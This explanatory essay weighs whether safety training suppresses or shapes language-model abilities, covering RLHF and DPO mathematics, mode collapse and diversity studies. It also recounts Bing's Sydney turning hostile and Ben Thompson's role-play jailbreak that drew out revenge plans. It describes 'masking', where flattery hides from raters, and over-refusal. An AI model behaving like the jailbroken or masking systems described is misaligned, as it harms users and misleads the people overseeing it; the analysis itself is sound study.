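# Does safety training suppress what an AI model can do, or shape it?

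## What the charge of lobotomy says, and how safety training works

Developers use safety training to try to make a language model refuse harmful requests, handle delicate ones well and hold certain values. It is part of post-training, which begins after the model has learned to predict text and also includes training for helpfulness, reasoning and character. Critics call safety training a lobotomy because they think it makes models less able, less original and less wise. Many alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, reply that it forms a usable character in a system that had none, with little loss of ability.

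The word "lobotomy" was in the headlines by February 2023. Microsoft had just opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's technology, to early testers. Some of them posted conversations in which it turned hostile or declared its love, at times under its internal code name, Sydney. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reported that users found the week-old product moody. *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (The Business Standard, 2023) reported that the chatbot had compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times columnist that he was not happily married. The article dates the first restrictions on the chatbot to 17 February.

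Microsoft responded by limiting users to 50 turns a day and 5 per session, where a turn is one question and one reply. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023), the company's post announcing the limits, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Tangermann's *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI* (2023) collected the reactions. A Reddit user wrote that "of course MS lobotomized her", and an editor at New Scientist complained that Microsoft had restricted the tool until it was useless.

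A cap of this kind requires no change to the model, because the software simply stopped passing questions on after the fifth. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* (2023) reported that Microsoft raised the limits within days to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported a later rise to 30 and 300. Some complaints went beyond the cap. Bing also began to end conversations that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023), and Tangermann quotes users who complained of very short answers even when they asked for detail. A turn limit does not shorten answers, so Microsoft may also have changed the instructions given to the model, a filter, or the model itself. None of these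 reports establishes which, and the episode by itself is not evidence about training.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts by teaching a network to predict text. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and receives a vast body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may produce more questions, because its training text includes exam papers and other lists of questions.

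Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect conversations in which an assistant answers well, either written by people or selected from the output of other models, and continue the same prediction training on them. The model learns to follow a question with an answer in an assistant's voice. However, these examples don't show which of two passable answers is better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that information. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

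1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A leads by one point, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process drifts towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the assistant's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. With that penalty, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

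Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, while lowering that of the other. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one replaces the reward model's score.

Both methods get their safety content from the data and the instructions to raters. If raters favour jokes, the same algorithm that produces a cautious model will produce a joking one. Developers can add safety content in several ways. One is to train on refusal data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals, ideally alongside similar-looking harmless requests that get a full answer. Leaving out the harmless requests risks over-refusal, where the model refuses or waters down its answers to requests that nobody should mind. Another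 way is to train on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle from a written list and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten answers. A model also replaces human raters in judging which of two answers is less harmful by those principles.

Character training aims at broader dispositions. Anthropic first used it on Claude 3, according to its account quoted in slides by Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF. The company wanted the model to have traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, and its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic describes character training as part of the phase that turns a predictive text model into an assistant.

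*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, points out that developers interleave fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer in mathematics or code. RLVR is part of post-training but has nothing to do with safety. A user who finds a new model duller than the previous one cannot tell from using it which of these steps is responsible.

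### Controls outside the model

Companies also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions the company places before the user's first message. Filters are separate programs that check questions or answers and block some of them. Usage limits, like Microsoft's cap, restrict how much a user can ask.

In the same week of February 2023, Ben Thompson ran into something that behaved like a filter on Bing. He wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that he asked Bing to pretend its rules did not apply and to describe how it would take revenge on a student who had published them. Several paragraphs of ideas appeared, but before he could take a screenshot, a line about not knowing how to discuss the topic replaced them. Safety training that worked would have made the model unlikely to write those paragraphs in the first place.

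The pattern repeated in spring 2026, when users of Anthropic's Claude said that the company had "nerfed" it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who found it had regressed too far to be trusted with complex engineering. Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded from Anthropic's report that the complaints were well founded, but that the faults lay in the harness, the software that feeds the model its context and runs its tools, and not in the models. One bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic also lists an edit to the system prompt that was meant to make answers shorter. This is the company's own diagnosis, but changes like these can clearly make a model seem worse overnight without altering its weights.

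In June 2026 researchers accused Anthropic of lobotomizing a new model, Fable 5, and in this case the company had reduced the model's performance deliberately. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* (2026), safeguards made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, and the company had planned to keep them invisible to users. After the protests it apologised and made them visible. Because the safeguards depended on the topic of a request, the model must still have had the ability they held back, so they restricted access to that ability rather than removing it.

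### The argument that training suppresses

With those controls set aside, a serious charge against the training remains. No single critic states all of it, and it is stronger assembled:

1. A base model has learned from an immense range of human writing, and it can produce many voices, opinions and ways of thinking, some of them better than any house style.
2. Post-training rewards what raters, company rules and public scoreboards approve of, which is a narrower range than the range of good answers.
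3. Rewarding the narrower range makes everything outside it rare, good answers along with bad ones, and an ordinary user cannot get them back by asking.
4. Part of what becomes rare is useful: vivid prose, blunt criticism, help with requests that only resemble dangerous ones.
5. Wisdom suffers most, because it often lies in rejecting a question as posed, admitting ignorance or taking an unpopular view seriously, and graders seldom reward any of these.
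6. Safety training supplies a large share of this pressure, more than protection from harm requires.

Safety training, on this argument, leaves models less useful and less wise than they could be.

*The Best AI Always Sucks* (2026) states the first two premises most bluntly, claiming that pre-training builds a living mind and post-training lobotomizes it. Its main evidence is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The essay reports that the average contest lasts 1.3 turns, with a prompt of about 70 words, and that length sways votes far more than any other feature of style. Companies that train for such votes get padded, bulleted prose. This is a plausible account of how approval and quality diverge, but it puts most of the blame on scoreboards and the taste of enthusiasts, which does not support the sixth premise.

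Critics of AI prose tend to share this difficulty. Lambert and the journalist Jasmine Sun, for example, both discuss post-training as a whole. Lambert argues in *Why AI writing is mid* that current training destroys any voice. Sun, summing up her 2026 Atlantic essay in her newsletter, writes that good writing is hard to evaluate and a low business priority, so other goals of post-training get in its way.

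Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has tested language models on poetry for years, comes closest to the third premise. In a comment on mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to fall into a few stock outputs, he suggests that base models may have unused creative ability that readers will never see as long as companies release only RLHF-trained versions. Elsewhere, he contrasts poetry by the GPT-4 base model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with poetry by "mode-collapsed ChatGPTs". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was itself an assistant with full post-training, so if he is right about its poems, the damage depends on how a company does that training.

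The Inspecting Intelligence essay makes the most careful case about wisdom. It takes up a worry of Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI and philosophy, that AI abilities lean towards short tasks with checkable answers and that models are worse than people at philosophy. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives no reward for either an honest "I don't know" or a wrong guess, so guessing can only help. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, against 16% for its predecessor o1. A habit of guessing is bad for philosophy, where the right reply is often that the question is confused. But the training at fault here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not safety training, and the essay reports no known measurement of whether models also learn to treat open questions as settled. The essay leans towards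 the view that the process is "suppressing rather than deleting", since sampling many answers, or asking for several at once, recovers real variety. It acknowledges that some habits of style return however often the user objects.

Thompson's complaint was different. He spent two hours drawing out Sydney, called it the most surprising experience with a computer of his life, and was disappointed whenever the program ran a search. He wanted "Sydney unleashed", and accuracy had little to do with it. A company that trains such a character away removes something that at least one attentive user valued, even if the model keeps every measured ability. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, has another objection. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he argues that safety work built on control is fundamentally flawed and that AI systems should develop genuine care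 for those around them. Control could be the wrong aim without reducing a model's abilities, so his view supports the complaint about wisdom more than the one about usefulness.

### The argument that training shapes

The opposing argument starts from a different picture of the base model:

1. A base model has no settled character. It continues text, and different openings call up different characters.
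2. Whoever releases it will get one of those characters, by choice or by accident, and an accident may look like Sydney.
3. Training on preferences, principles and traits makes one character the default, and its traits carry over to situations that the training never covered.
4. The abilities of the base model survive this, and most of what disappears is failure: abuse, invention, answers that ignore the question.

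Safety training then forms an assistant, and no earlier assistant existed for it to damage.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* states the first premise, that the language model has no values of its own but can simulate personas that do, and that training shifts its default persona within the range the training data offers. Thompson quotes a similar idea from janus, a pseudonymous researcher, who guessed in the week of the Bing affair that such characters form discrete basins and that being able to select one might matter a great deal for alignment. This fits Microsoft's observation in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person questioning it. But Sydney is poor evidence about untrained models, because none of these accounts settles what post-training the model behind Bing had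 already had.

The third premise has experimental support, though the evidence is uncomfortable because it concerns bad behaviour. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes in an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026) how training an aligned model on one narrow bad behaviour can produce unrelated kinds of misbehaviour. So training can form traits that spread, but it doesn't follow that good traits spread as readily as bad ones.

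Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, defends the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His defence bears mostly on the fourth premise. He was answering people in the safety community who thought the research had done net harm, and he does not discuss the lobotomy charge. He argues that researchers can hardly work on difficult alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solution, that more ambitious schemes use the same components, and that RLHF fixed pervasive problems in models that had only been pre-trained.

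Some critics argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and so hastens dangerous progress. Christiano replied that RLHF had little effect on the bottom line at the time, because imitating good examples works nearly as well. He later added in a footnote that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the training that would have replaced it. When one commenter objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Christiano replied that the measured gain from RLHF was real but modest. He credited ChatGPT's success to its conversational form, its ease of access and the fact that the public had not noticed how good GPT-3 was.

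Neither position in this exchange favors one camp over the other. If the commenter was right, RLHF is strong enough to make a product, and presumably strong enough to spoil one. If Christiano was right, RLHF is less likely to have either destroyed a mind or created a character. He was also comparing RLHF with other ways of training an assistant, which leaves open the critics' question of how much an assistant trained by any method has lost relative to the base model.

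Christiano's other reply addresses the objection that RLHF "covers up problems" by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that looks fine but is bad. He granted that such cases exist. But he argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them under a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results, and that without RLHF developers would use cruder fixes that hide as much. This is a good defence of the research programme, but it doesn't establish whether a particular assistant has good dispositions or only appears to.

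### Five possible outcomes

Both sides accept that training changes what a model does, but they disagree about what underlies the change. It helps to distinguish a model's capacity from its default. Its capacity is what it can do when someone prompts it fairly or gives it a little extra training to bring an ability out. Its default is what it does when it isn't prompted to do otherwise.

| Outcome | What happens | Everyday example |
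|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The capacity is gone. Neither fair prompting nor light training brings it back. | An assistant could once translate into Welsh. Now it writes nonsense, and a batch of Welsh examples does not help. |
| Blocking | The capacity remains, but the user cannot reach it. | A parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The model has the information and refuses. |
| Changed default | The usual behaviour is different, and the old behaviour is there for the asking. | Asked for a birthday poem, the assistant rhymes. Asked for one without rhymes, it writes that too. |
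| Formed trait | A disposition appears and carries over to situations outside the training. | After training on admitting mistakes in arithmetic, the assistant also admits that it got a recipe wrong. |
| Masking | A trait disappears from the outputs while its cause stays. | Flattery stops in the kinds of chat that raters check. In a long exchange about the user's novel it returns. |

Erasure and blocking are both suppression, because both leave the user without the capability. A changed default or a formed trait is shaping. Masking looks like shaping until the right test reveals what was hidden. A single disappointing answer seldom shows which of these has happened. A refusal may come from a model that has lost the knowledge or from one that still has it, and only deliberate tests can distinguish the two.

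The word "lobotomy" covers nearly all of this, as well as the outside controls. *AI Lobotomy*, by oriongemini, lists under that term programs that sanitise answers, a forced "both sides" framing, summaries that shorten what the model sees of the conversation, a lower temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) and RLHF. Users may resent all of these, but a company can reset the temperature in a second, whereas it would have to retrain the model to restore an erased ability.

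From the mid-1930s into the 1950s, surgeons performed lobotomies to try to relieve severe mental illness. They cut nerve fibres connecting the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the rest of the brain. The prefrontal cortex is important for planning and judgement. Many patients became calmer, but many also became apathetic, and some died. The comparison with safety training has some basis, because a patient could lose most of his initiative and still converse and do passably on an intelligence test. Critics suspect a similar loss in models that excel on benchmarks.

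The analogy is misleading in other respects. A lobotomy patient was a particular person before the operation, whereas a base model can produce many different characters and has no fixed one. The analogy fits better when a company retrains an assistant that its users already know. Training also makes small changes to a great many weights rather than cutting connections, and whether those changes put an ability out of reach has to be tested case by case. Finally, severed fibres do not grow back, but a developer can keep a copy of the base model and start again from it. Customers cannot do the same if the company keeps that copy to itself.

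## How preference training reweights a base model's answers

The reward and the KL penalty in RLHF form a single objective. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises

(average of r(y) over the trained model's answers) − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form:

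π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the score, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the exponential in the formula.

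In the convention above, a larger β means a stronger penalty, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for the inverse, so a larger β in that paper means a weaker penalty. The starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning already, but the mathematics is the same for a raw base model.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for the first line of a story and the model has three candidates. Raters slightly prefer the polished line to the conventional one, and they dislike the strange one.

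| Opening line | Starting probability | Reward | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Polished | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Strange | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0000006 |

At β = 1 the factors are about 2.72, 3.32 and 1. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 1.36, 1.49 and 0.05, which total 2.90, and dividing each product by that total gives the fourth column. At β = 0.1 the exponents are ten times as large, and the factors become about 22,000, 163,000 and 1. The reward gap of 0.2, which had little effect at β = 1, makes the polished line nearly seven times as likely as the conventional one.

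The polished line still doesn't get all the probability. That would score 1.12 (a reward of 1.2 minus a penalty of 0.08), while the mixture in the last column scores 1.13 and the untrained model scores 1.04. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any model falls short of the best score by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*. Training on this objective therefore pulls the model towards one fixed target, π\*.

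That target erases nothing, because dividing each number in the last column by its factor and rescaling recovers the original 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal solution gives some probability to every answer if the starting model did, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be useless in practice. The strange line used to turn up once in 20 attempts and now turns up about once in 1.7 million. Someone who asked a hundred times a day would wait about 46 years for it. The line may have been bad or the only original one of the three. The formula treats both cases alike because its only input from the raters is the reward.

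Whether a user can get the strange line back by asking for it depends on whether the reward takes account of the request. Suppose the prompt asks for something strange, and the starting model gives the strange line a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If raters reward strange lines when the prompt asks for them, training raises the strange line's probability further. But if the strange line still gets a reward of 0 and the others get 1.0 and 1.2, it appears only about once in 10,000 attempts after training at β = 0.1. In the ideal case, then, the critics' premise that users cannot recover lost answers by asking holds only where the reward ignores the request.

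### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive how training changes the probabilities of two answers when raters disagree about them. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives y a reward that is log(p/(1 − p)) higher than the reward for y′. Substituting that difference into the ideal solution gives their proposition that the new probability of y is proportional to its starting probability, π₀(y), times p^(1/β), and the new probability of y′ is proportional to π₀(y′) times (1 − p)^(1/β).

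Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal odds and raters split 60 to 40 between them, a ratio of 1.5. At β = 0.1, training raises that ratio to the tenth power, about 58, so the majority's answer appears about 98% of the time. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a split of 80 to 20 becomes 99.9999%. Even 55 to 45 becomes 88 to 12, and only an exact tie leaves the odds unchanged. If the starting model instead favours the minority's answer by ten to one, a 60 to 40 split at the same β still brings the majority's answer to 85%. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to the same paper, so the power is between 10 and 100. DPO has the same ideal solution, so the result applies to it too.

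Whether this is a loss depends on why the raters disagreed. If 60% of them noticed an arithmetic slip and 40% missed it, a model that avoids the slip 98% of the time is better than one that reproduces the raters' split. In the public preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree with one another 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise. But if the split reflects taste or politics, the answer that 40% of people prefer now appears less than 2% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also give an example from geometry. If 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions, a model that tries those every time will keep failing on a problem that can only be solved with coordinates.

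They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which uses one coefficient for both a bonus for spreading probability over many answers and a pull towards answers that are likely under the starting model. Their method gives the bonus its own weight, α, and training then raises the raters' shares to the power 1/α. At α = 1, a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40 in the trained model, provided the starting model gives both answers equal probability. They got the best results from a setting between α = 1 and ordinary training. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, but on hard ones the more varied model overtook it once both had many attempts.

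### Is the collapse built in?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, go further. They argue that a perfect algorithm with unlimited computing power would still produce a narrow model under common settings, because the target itself is narrow. Their main tool is a comparison of two answers:

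log(new odds) = log(old odds) + (reward gap)/β.

When two answers start equally likely, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. With β = 0.001, a value described as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by more than 10^43. When two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same whatever β is. This is usual in maths training, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. An unusual correct proof becomes more likely as wrong answers become less likely, but its odds against the usual proof don't change. A rare answer can overtake a common one only if it earns a higher reward and β is small enough. In the story example, the polished line becomes more likely than the conventional one once β falls below about 1.9.

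To prevent mode collapse, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards but keep the KL penalty. They give every answer above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly cancels the starting model's bias against it, so the target distribution makes all these answers equally likely. This suggests that "designed to mode collapse" describes the usual choice of rewards and β better than it describes the objective in general. The same objective also reproduces the raters' split exactly when β = 1 and the starting model is neutral.

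Researchers also disagree about which half of the objective reduces the variety of a model's answers. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as only counteracting it. The formula supports the second view. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to whichever answer has the highest reward, so removing the penalty would reduce variety further. But Slocum and colleagues are right that a developer with only one coefficient cannot increase variety without also tying the model more closely to its starting point.

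### Where real networks depart from the formula

Real networks don't meet the formula's two assumptions, that training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately and that training runs until nothing improves.

Reinforcement learning works from a limited number of answers that the model itself generates, so a good answer that never comes up is never rewarded. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their starting odds. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but evidently not all did, and equal rewards can't explain a switch to 2. Chance is a likely cause, since a number that happens to come up more often early in training is reinforced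 more often. Real training can therefore narrow a model's answers more than the formula predicts.

Training can also stop well short of that point. When the same researchers trained a model on open-ended chat requests, two standard algorithms reduced the average number of distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88. These differences are within the margin of error, though other researchers have measured clearer losses of variety. How far training moves a model from its base depends on both β and how long its developers train it.

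Shared weights cause a larger departure from the formula, in which each prompt has its own solution and training on one has no effect on another, because a network uses the same weights to produce every answer. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. They left every question about work and family out of the training. The trained models favoured the rewarded side as strongly on those two topics as on the ones they had trained on, and they also leaned that way when answering in their own words. The training also made them worse at taking the opposite side on request.

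Users' prompts differ from the ones a company trained on, so the model's answers depend on how the network generalises, which the formula cannot predict. A preference taught on a few hundred questions can become a general disposition. Defenders of safety training hope this happens with honesty, but caution taught on dangerous requests could also spread to harmless ones.

Shared weights also limit the result that nothing is erased. In the ideal solution, dividing out the factors recovers the base model's probabilities. But a trained network only approximates that solution, and training has overwritten its old weights, so nobody can recover the base model from it by arithmetic. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has kept a particular ability.

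### Does post-training only select style and format?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This claim about real networks resembles the formula, but the formula can't establish it. A language model gives some probability to every string of words, so reweighting could in principle raise the probability of a correct proof from one in 10^40 to near certainty, and most people would call that a new ability.

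Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in their 2023 paper LIMA ("less is more for alignment"). They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on only 1,000 examples and got a strong instruction follower. Lin and colleagues later developed URIAL, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts a carefully written prompt with a few examples before the user's question. They also found that alignment had mostly changed the model's choice of stylistic words. Both results show that a model can acquire an assistant's manner with little or no fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about its abilities, because a model can sound like an expert without having an expert's knowledge.

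Critics pointed out that a few examples usually don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replied in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that both sides had left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. They proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that, given a model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

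Some of the programs they found are tiny. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program, which holds about as much information as a short paragraph of text, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion version's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Even shorter programs may achieve the same scores, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest.

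Other results in the same paper count against a strong reading of the hypothesis. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a large adjustment, a program of about 6 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After the developers' own post-training, the model could reach 82.8%, and short programs worked nearly as well as long ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes abilities easy to access. However, they acknowledge that the developers included GSM8K training data in the post-training, so part of the gain may be ordinary learning of the task.

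In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from substance inside the network. They froze all of the base version of Llama 2 except the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token. They then trained that layer to imitate the fully trained chat version, so any improvement had to come from choosing words differently. On average, this recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

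One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows what the base model still got wrong with the new last layer. The question asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, each with a price per dozen and a number of dozens. The original base model added up the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it worked through the quantities step by step in the chat model's style, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct answer, 694. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that nothing restricts "superficial" knowledge to the last layer, and that other short programs reach much better maths scores. This weakens Chen and colleagues' case that the missing 42% in maths is deep knowledge.

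The results for safety differed from those for maths. On AdvBench, a set of harmful questions, the new last layer alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score from 3.84 to 1.00, the same as the chat model's. The URIAL prompt lowered it to 1.29. LIMA's examples raised it to 4.63, so learning to answer like an assistant did not by itself teach the model to decline. The chat model also differed most from the base model in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, and the last layer could reproduce nearly all of that difference. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench, so these scores don't show whether the altered model still answered harmless questions. But if changing the last layer is enough to make a model refuse, refusal doesn't require removing knowledge from the layers below, which were unchanged from pre-training in this experiment.

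## Loss of diversity, randomness and originality

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from. This is the best-supported part of the case for suppression in ordinary use, where anyone who asks a chatbot for ten jokes may notice it. Kirk and colleagues published an early measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), that study found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single text and across texts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when the model followed general instructions. People who compare summaries for RLHF mostly judge their quality rather than their harmfulness, so safety training is an unlikely cause of that loss.

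### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an openly published recipe. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had DPO, and the third had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

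They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 7. The post-trained models favoured 7 much more heavily, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. When the researchers asked for ten numbers in one reply, the frequencies evened out, and three of the four large post-trained models produced a more even spread than the base model. But the post-trained models did so by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. A truly random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, as did the base models' lists, while the post-trained models' lists most often had none.

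A single line of code produces better random numbers than any of these models, so the practical loss is small. The loss matters more in games where a predictable player loses. In West and Potts' version of hide-and-seek, the opponent could read the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A perfectly unpredictable player would survive about 85% of rounds. The large base model survived 75.5%, Llama-Instruct 31.0% and the full Tulu version 33.2%. At rock paper scissors, every model lost more rounds than it won, but the gap was smallest for the base model. West and Potts note that the weaker play of post-trained models may be good for safety, since people use unpredictable strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings.

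The poetry test compared the base model, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu, all at 70 billion parameters, on four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each model entered five poems per topic. Paid annotators compared 720 pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and annotators preferred its poem on only one topic. Its coffee poem has neurotransmitters that "go insane", while Tulu's describes coffee as "a soothing friend". Across the poems, annotators' preference rose somewhat with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08).

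The contest was small and picked out each model's best poem rather than its average one. The prompts didn't ask for originality, so the test measured the models' defaults. Still, it shows how training on preferences can remove a quality that readers recognise but don't vote for.

West and Potts did not test any training recipe without its safety data, so they can't tell how much of the loss safety training caused. Their results suggest that general preference training caused more of it than safety training did. Generating random numbers and playing hide-and-seek have little to do with harm, and in three of the four combinations of game and model size, the Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning ranked second, behind the base model.

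### Do different models give the same answers?

If all assistants narrow towards the same answers, users can't get more variety by switching companies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings, and used these to score the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to advertise an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

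As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because randomly paired answers usually respond to different requests, while any two sensible replies to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues, they measured pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

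The best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, is still striking after this correction. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original study's answers from 43 open models, and in 80.5% of a fresh sample from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody knows how often people would choose it given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

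Neither study establishes what causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from pre-training data, alignment, memorisation or something else. Models that learned from much the same internet text could have converged on rivers before anyone trained them to be assistants, so these results provide very little evidence about the effects of safety training.

### Which stage of training narrows a model?

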